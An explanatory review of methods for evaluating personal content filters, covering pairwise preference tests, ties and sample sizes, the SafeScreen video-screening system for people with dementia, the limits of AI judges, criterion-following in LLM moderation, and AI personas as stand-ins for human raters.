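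A preference between two feeds is only meaningful if people can tell them apart. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested this with feeds made from posts that Twitter had recommended to each participant. One feed used Twitter's usual ranking, and the other favoured a value the participant held strongly, such as caring or tradition. The feeds were unlabelled and appeared in random positions. Participants identified the value-based feed 76.1% of the time. In another experiment, 250 people set their own weights for up to 19 values and identified the resulting feed 63.4% of the time.

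If everyone who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, a recognition rate of 63.4% means that only about 27% of answers came from people who could. A personal filter with effects this subtle might win only about 63% of comparisons even if everyone who noticed the difference preferred it. Evaluators could ask both which feed the user prefers and which one follows the user's settings.

### Position, ties and inconsistent choices

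An option's position can influence whether people choose it. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers who matched astronomical images favoured those nearer the reference image, especially in phases with many similar options. The effect was small, but it could matter when two filters are nearly equal. If 10% of answers go to the left-hand feed because of its position and the rest split evenly, a filter that is always on the left wins 55% of the time. Randomising the sides removes this advantage. Showing the same person the same pair again with the sides swapped is less reliable because, as *FiRE* (2026) notes, people may remember their earlier judgement. With videos, evaluators should also randomise which one plays first.

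Evaluators need a rule for counting ties. In the feed interviews, the interview feeds won 62% of comparisons if the evaluator drops neutral answers, and 60% if each neutral answer counts as half a win. Forcing a choice avoids ties, but *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects that the data then record a clear preference and a reluctant guess in the same way.

Two systems can tie without being equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined comparisons of language models in which 30% to 40% of results were ties. Ties were more common for very easy questions, and ignoring them when updating the models' ratings improved predictions by 1% to 3%. Two video filters will often tie because both show the same harmless cartoon. Giving parents separate options for "both are fine" and "neither is acceptable" would be more useful than a single button for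 ties.

Some choices form a cycle. A mother might prefer filter A to B because it shows less violence, B to C because it is more educational, and C to A because it offers more variety. Bradley-Terry scores can't represent such a cycle. If she made each choice 70% of the time, the model would give all three filters the same score. Repeating a few pairs after a delay would help show whether the cycle was stable or a mistake.

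A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. If three parents rank the filters A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever filter is chosen for the whole group, two of the three parents would prefer another, but each parent could have their own first choice. Tam and colleagues found majority cycles in 7% of their sets of videos.

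### How many comparisons?

A set of n items has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so 20 videos make 190 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Evaluators seldom need all of them. For each set of 50 paintings, Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 pairs, and in a separate check, rankings from that many pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the full ranking. Comparing 612 pairs is still far more work than most parents would accept. Ranking small groups is quicker, since putting six videos in order gives the order within each of their 15 pairs.

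Comparing just two filters also takes more answers than one might expect. For an 80% chance of showing that a preference differs from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly:

| True preference for filter A | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 780 |

A study of users in general can collect each comparison from a different person, but a claim about one mother requires her to make all the comparisons, each on a different sample of videos. One person can make only a limited number of comparisons, so a typical study could detect a strong personal preference but not a slight one.

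### Adding "acceptable to me"

A filter can win most comparisons and still be unfit to use. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two posts moderators should deal with first. Their choices can rank posts by priority but don't show whether either post should be removed. Similarly, DIY-MOD's comparisons were between two altered versions of each post, so a preference for one doesn't show that it was acceptable. Even in the feeds based on interviews, participants disliked 22% of the posts.

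The remedy is to ask whether each option is acceptable as well as which is better. An invented set of 100 comparisons shows why:

| | Both acceptable | Only A acceptable | Only B acceptable | Neither acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prefers A | 10 | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| User prefers B | 8 | 0 | 5 | 17 |

Filter A wins 70% of the comparisons, but its output is acceptable in only 30. In 65 cases, the user would reject both filters.

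For individual videos, the extra question supplies the missing cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds this cut-off into a preference model by including the option of rejecting everything. An item is acceptable if it scores above that option and unacceptable if it scores below. If a parent has already ranked 40 videos by suitability and answers consistently, six well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find her cut-off.

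Tam and colleagues asked annotators to mark each video "reject", "borderline" or "accept" before ranking it, and kept each person's verdicts separate. This order seems wise because a mediocre video may look acceptable after a dreadful one. For whole feeds, evaluators should also ask whether the feed contains anything the filter should have hidden, since a parent may like 19 of 20 videos and be horrified by the other.

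A person's ratings and comparisons will sometimes conflict. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) collected both for generated videos, and followed the ratings when they clearly contradicted a comparison. That is a reasonable rule for judging whether a video completes a set task. But if a parent prefers a video she has just called unacceptable, it would be better to ask her why, because she may have pressed the wrong button or been thinking about what her child would enjoy.

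## Simulated users and AI judges

The tests described so far need people to label items, try out a filter or choose between two. That is a problem when the user has dementia, because an evaluator would have to show him upsetting videos to find out which ones upset him. Developers can avoid this by inventing a user. They write a synthetic profile stating, for example, that a man cannot bear sirens, and count it as an error if the filter lets through a video with a siren.

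Someone still has to compare each decision with the profile, and developers often leave this to an AI judge, a language model that scores another system's output. A test can then run overnight without human participants, but its value depends on how realistic the profiles are and how good the judge is.

### How SafeScreen chooses a video

SafeScreen searches YouTube for videos that suit a vulnerable viewer. Zhao and colleagues tested it for reminiscence therapy, which encourages people with dementia to talk about their past.

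A language model first rates the viewer's request for risk. If the viewer asks for videos about funerals or car crashes, a carer has to give permission. Permission lifts the general restriction on the topic, but SafeScreen still checks for the viewer's own triggers. The model then picks out the parts of the viewer's profile that are relevant to the request, and the software fetches three to five candidate videos.

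Next, the model writes five or six questions about the videos. For a patient who is sensitive to loud noises and wants to see cars, the questions might cover whether a video contains revving engines or screeching tyres, and whether it shows cars from the 1950s and 1960s. A separate system, VideoRAG, answers the questions using a frame every two seconds and an audio transcript from the first five minutes of each video. It also records when the evidence appears and a confidence level.

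Finally, a language model reads these answers and approves or rejects the video. It considers one candidate at a time and rejects any that contains a violation. The patient sees the first video that passes, and a carer can check the evidence at the times given. If every candidate fails, SafeScreen shows nothing and explains why.

Zhao and colleagues tested SafeScreen with 30 AI-generated profiles of about 100 words each, describing people aged 73 to 85 with early or moderate dementia. Each profile came with three requests: one that matched the person's interests, one on an unrelated topic, and a "tricky" one that came close to a documented trigger. SafeScreen examined an average of 1.35 videos for simple and moderate requests and 2.05 for high-risk ones.

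### What the AI judge scored

The judge, a DeepSeek model, scored all 90 cases from 1 to 5 on three measures. Two researchers with a background in dementia care scored 18 of them:

| Measure | What it covers | AI judge, 90 cases | Researchers, 18 cases | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety coverage | Whether the questions targeted the relevant triggers | 4.26 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| Sensibleness | Whether the decision fits the strength of the evidence | 4.42 | 3.5 | 0.92 |
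| Groundedness | Whether the reasoning reports the evidence accurately | 4.26 | 4.0 | 0.94 |

All three measures rate SafeScreen's reasoning, and none requires anyone to check the video. If a siren sounds after three minutes, SafeScreen might query VideoRAG about sirens, get a report that there are none, and approve the video, accurately citing that report. SafeScreen would deserve a 5 on every measure, even though the patient would hear a siren. The same would happen if the siren came in the sixth minute, after the part of the video that VideoRAG analyzes.

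Zhao and colleagues chose this approach because they think earlier work established VideoRAG's accuracy, and they wanted to test the decisions based on it. Those decisions are worth testing, since a system that fails to ask about sirens is no use to this patient. But the scores can't show how many of the approved videos were safe, let alone whether a patient would have found them comforting or distressing.

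The scoring guide is also lenient about missing evidence. Approving a video when VideoRAG answered "unknown" earns 3 or 4 for sensibleness. Zhao and colleagues argue that showing harmful content to vulnerable people is worse than being overcautious, so an unanswered question about a serious trigger should be a reason to reject the video.

The averages hide some failures. The standard deviations, between 0.95 and 1.16, are too large for every score to have been 3 or higher, so the judge must have given at least one 1 or 2 on each measure. For sensibleness, a 1 can mean that SafeScreen approved a video in which VideoRAG had confirmed a trigger. Zhao and colleagues set zero tolerance for such approvals but do not report how many there were, a number that would be more useful than the three averages.

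### Can 18 cases validate the judge?

Zhao and colleagues regard the high kappas as evidence that the AI judge can stand in for experts. They used a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between scores more than small ones.

The sensibleness figures are hard to reconcile. The researchers' average was 3.5 and the judge's was 4.42, although the judge's average covers all 90 cases. Weighted kappa falls when one rater scores higher than the other. If the judge had also averaged 4.42 on the 18 shared cases, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.84, however the scores were distributed. Either the judge scored those cases well below its usual average, which would make them unrepresentative, or the reported 0.92 measures something else, such as agreement between the two researchers. The paper does not give the judge's average for the 18 cases, which would help settle this.

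Even if the kappa of 0.92 is correct, it has limited value. It would show that the researchers and the judge applied the scoring guide in the same way. But the survey gave the researchers the profile, the request, VideoRAG's answers and SafeScreen's decision, but not the video, so they would probably have missed a siren that VideoRAG missed.

### Differing from YouTube is not a measure of safety

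Zhao and colleagues also compared SafeScreen's choices with YouTube's top search result. When SafeScreen approved the first video it examined, that video matched YouTube's top result in 20.6% of cases. When it examined two or three videos, its final choice matched the top result in 7.1% of cases. They conclude that SafeScreen filters out content optimised for engagement 80% to 93% of the time.

The comparison does not support this. When the first candidate passed, SafeScreen had not rejected anything, yet its choice differed from YouTube's in about 79% of cases. Those differences must have arisen before the screening, probably because SafeScreen rewrites the request before it searches. YouTube's top result may also have been safe, and a program that picked videos at random would differ from YouTube almost every time.

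A fairer test would have people watch both videos in full, without knowing which system chose which, and count the triggers from the profile in each.

### Triggers that nobody has written down

SafeScreen's test uses invented patients whose profiles already list their triggers, so it measures how well the system uses information it already has. Finding out what upsets a real patient may be the harder part of the job. A patient's daughter, for example, may know only that her father became agitated while the television was on. Zhao and colleagues say that their profiles do not represent the population of people with dementia, and they call for clinical studies.

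Developers could make synthetic profiles more realistic by giving the filter less information than the evaluator. For example, the filter might receive only the fact that a man leaves the room when an ambulance passes, while the evaluator's answer key lists sirens as a trigger. The filter would then have to infer the trigger.

The answer key also needs checking. *PSG-Agent* (2025) tests safety filters for AI assistants with 2,900 cases, each with a request, a user profile and an expected decision to allow or refuse. Human evaluators rated 86% of the expected decisions as high quality and 79% of the cases as strongly sensitive to the profile. In the remaining cases, a filter might score well without using the profile much, or lose marks for not matching a doubtful decision.

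Evaluators can avoid using an AI judge by giving a simulated user fixed rules. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) did this for student forum comments and restaurant reviews. One simulated moderator accepted strongly worded complaints but flagged vague ones and pure venting. A language model sorted each comment into categories, and if-then rules then determined the right decision. The model's categories matched human labels 89% of the time, so some decisions treated as correct may be wrong. Like other simulated users, these moderators are also more consistent than real people.

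### Does the filter follow its instructions?

If a filter really uses a profile, some of its decisions should change when the profile does. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested something similar in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They had models judge the same text under different criteria. The appearance criterion covers offensive wording, the intention criterion covers an author's harmful aims, and the demonstration criterion covers usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to kill someone and get away with it is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because it contains no method.

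Existing datasets do not label texts by these criteria, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features and converted the scores into labels with fixed formulas. The label was "unsafe" under each criterion if:

appearance: offensive wording > 2

intention: harmful theme > 3, approval > 3, and approval − neutrality > 2

demonstration: harmful theme > 3, and either procedural steps > 4 or imitable detail > 4

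Four other models then judged the texts under one criterion at a time. For each pair of criteria, a model got credit only if both of its answers were right. When the two labels differ, a model that ignores the criterion always scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 25%. The models did worst at distinguishing intention from demonstration. When these criteria required different answers, the models got both right in the following shares of cases:

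| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 25% | 29% | 28% | 31% |
| X-Sensitive | 34% | 39% | 22% | 29% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 47% | 53% | 38% | 24% |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 17% | 6% | 15% |

On ToxicChat's original labels, which combine several kinds of harm, the same models were 90% to 94% accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The models did better at distinguishing appearance from demonstration, with scores from 30% to 86%.

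Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. Five people labelled a sample of 200 texts, and their majority answer matched the derived label for 82% of texts on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration. These mismatches are too few to explain scores as low as 6%, especially as the sample deliberately included many texts on which intention and demonstration differed. The models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may follow criteria more closely.

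The same scoring would also work for personal filters. An evaluator could pair one hospital video with the profiles of the former nurse and the child from the earlier example, and give credit only if the filter shows the video to the nurse and withholds it from the child. SafeScreen's test could not check this directly because it gave each profile its own requests.

### Written policies or past decisions

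A filter can learn what its user wants from written instructions or from examples. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using the policy of the social network Bluesky. Its dataset, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts: 1,000 random ones, 1,000 Bluesky's moderation service had labelled harmful, 1,000 similar posts it had not labelled, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post (kappa 0.81), and a third settled disagreements.

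The written instructions ranged from 242 words of label definitions to a full policy of 3,014 words. For the other approach, the models saw ten past decisions for each type of harm and ten safe posts. The best results came from "prototypical" examples, the most typical posts for each label. On the random posts, the F1 scores were:

| Model | Full written policy | Prototypical examples |
|---|---|---|
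| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of the random posts, about 27, were unsafe, so catching one more would raise a model's recall by about four points. The small differences between policy and examples therefore mean little. A better reason to prefer written instructions is that the examples contained images and were much slower to process.

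The models flagged too much without detailed rules, and adding them roughly halved the flagging rates. But even a long policy leaves some cases open. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 chose different labels, two researchers independently judged which decision was better, and their agreement was weak (kappa = 0.27). A profile entry such as "sensitive to loud noises" leaves far more to interpretation than Bluesky's 3,014-word policy.

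Examples chosen for similarity to the post under review worked much worse in this study because the models flagged too many posts. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) found the opposite with a text version of the same dataset in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They tested two models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Giving the models the five most similar posts with their labels raised Jev's ROC AUC from 0.893 to 0.936 and Laya's from 0.521 to 0.661.

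The choice of examples may explain the conflict. Majumdar and colleagues showed the models far more harmful posts than safe ones, while Mazzoni and Failla used the nearest posts regardless of label. Mazzoni and Failla also drew their examples from ModerationBench itself, which includes many posts picked for their resemblance to others in the dataset, so useful precedents may have been unusually easy to find. On another dataset, of offensive tweets, similar examples reduced Laya's ROC AUC from 0.800 to 0.702.

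Past decisions are also useful only while they reflect current wishes. For *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform RedNote. A policy change gave 10,000 of them new labels. CaseLaw finds up to 16 similar past cases and decides by a vote among those that are similar enough. After the researchers updated the labels in its library, its average recall fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while that of a model that relied on the written policy fell from about 50% to 46%.

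The comparison favours CaseLaw, which had 40,000 labelled cases to draw on. A platform can pay moderators to relabel thousands of posts when its policy changes, but a parent who now wants to allow slapstick would rather change one sentence in the filter's instructions. Changing the instructions halfway through a test would be a good way to check whether a personal filter follows the new ones.

### How far to trust an AI judge

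*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Personal triggers may be hard to recognise for a similar reason, since a hospital tour can distress someone without containing anything that looks harmful.

Judges can also be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether medical AI systems responded appropriately when they lacked important facts. On a sample of 50 items, all four AI judges approved more responses than the stricter clinician. The human raters' approval rates ranged from 52% to 70%, so how lenient a judge appears depends partly on which human rater it is compared with. Using several AI judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes.

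Evaluators usually choose the AI judge that agrees best with a single rating for each item, which has the same drawback as scoring a filter against majority labels. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the judge chosen by common methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

Evaluators can also test the judge by planting errors. They could take a justified SafeScreen approval, change the record so that VideoRAG reports a siren, and see whether the judge's sensibleness score drops to 1. They would have to give the judge the video as well as the record to find out whether it notices errors that the record doesn't show.

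### AI personas as stand-ins for raters

A more ambitious idea is to have a language model play the user. The model receives a persona, which is a description of a real person, and says which videos that person would want to hide. Researchers call a persona with detailed personal information a digital twin.

Early results with simulated users looked good. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted people's answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%, which was 87.7% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers when asked the same questions again.

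Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put new questions to people from the same group and to their twins. They ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, and measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
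| No model, random answers | 0.629 |

Hundreds of personal answers therefore improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the person. For a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was about 0.20. With demographic details alone, it was 0.145, so the extra information helped slightly to distinguish between people.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain how twins can look accurate without capturing how individuals differ. They divide each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If most people give similar answers, predicting the average for everyone produces small errors. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

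Some participants had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable rather than noise. Most of this stable part was specific to a person and a question, like one family's dislike of hospital videos. The language model recovered about a tenth of that part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Richer personas and newer models helped little, and fine-tuning on human answers made the result worse.

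These figures come from survey questions and may be different for videos. But a personal filter is meant to account for the ways a person's preferences differ from the majority's, and an AI persona that always gave the majority's answer would miss everything unusual about a family like Family C.

Personas did better when their information was relevant to the question. On questions about support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation, compared with less than 1% on most other questions. A persona used to judge hospital videos may therefore benefit more from the fact that a child has just had an operation than from a hundred answers about the family's spending habits.

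Newer research on offensive language supports the earlier finding that demographic details reveal little about individuals. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicted individual judgements with a balanced accuracy of 58.7% without raters' demographic details and at most 58.9% with them. The details helped more when the researchers averaged the predictions over many people. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how raters judged the same text.

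Giving a model more details about a person can make its predictions worse. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested combinations of eight traits on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity survey. Four of the five models did best with one to three traits, and one did best with none. The highest agreement with the survey's ratings was a weighted kappa of 0.323. Personas can also exaggerate group loyalties. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), models playing people with extreme political views judged harmful content more harshly when it targeted their own side.

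AI personas can also be wrong about group averages. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used GPT-5.2 with personas to estimate how offensive different age groups found texts. Confidence intervals based on the AI ratings alone contained the true value only 13.3% of the time. Adding some human ratings raised this to 95%. An evaluation of a personal filter could similarly have an AI persona label a large set of videos, ask the real user about a random sample of them, and use her answers to correct the score.
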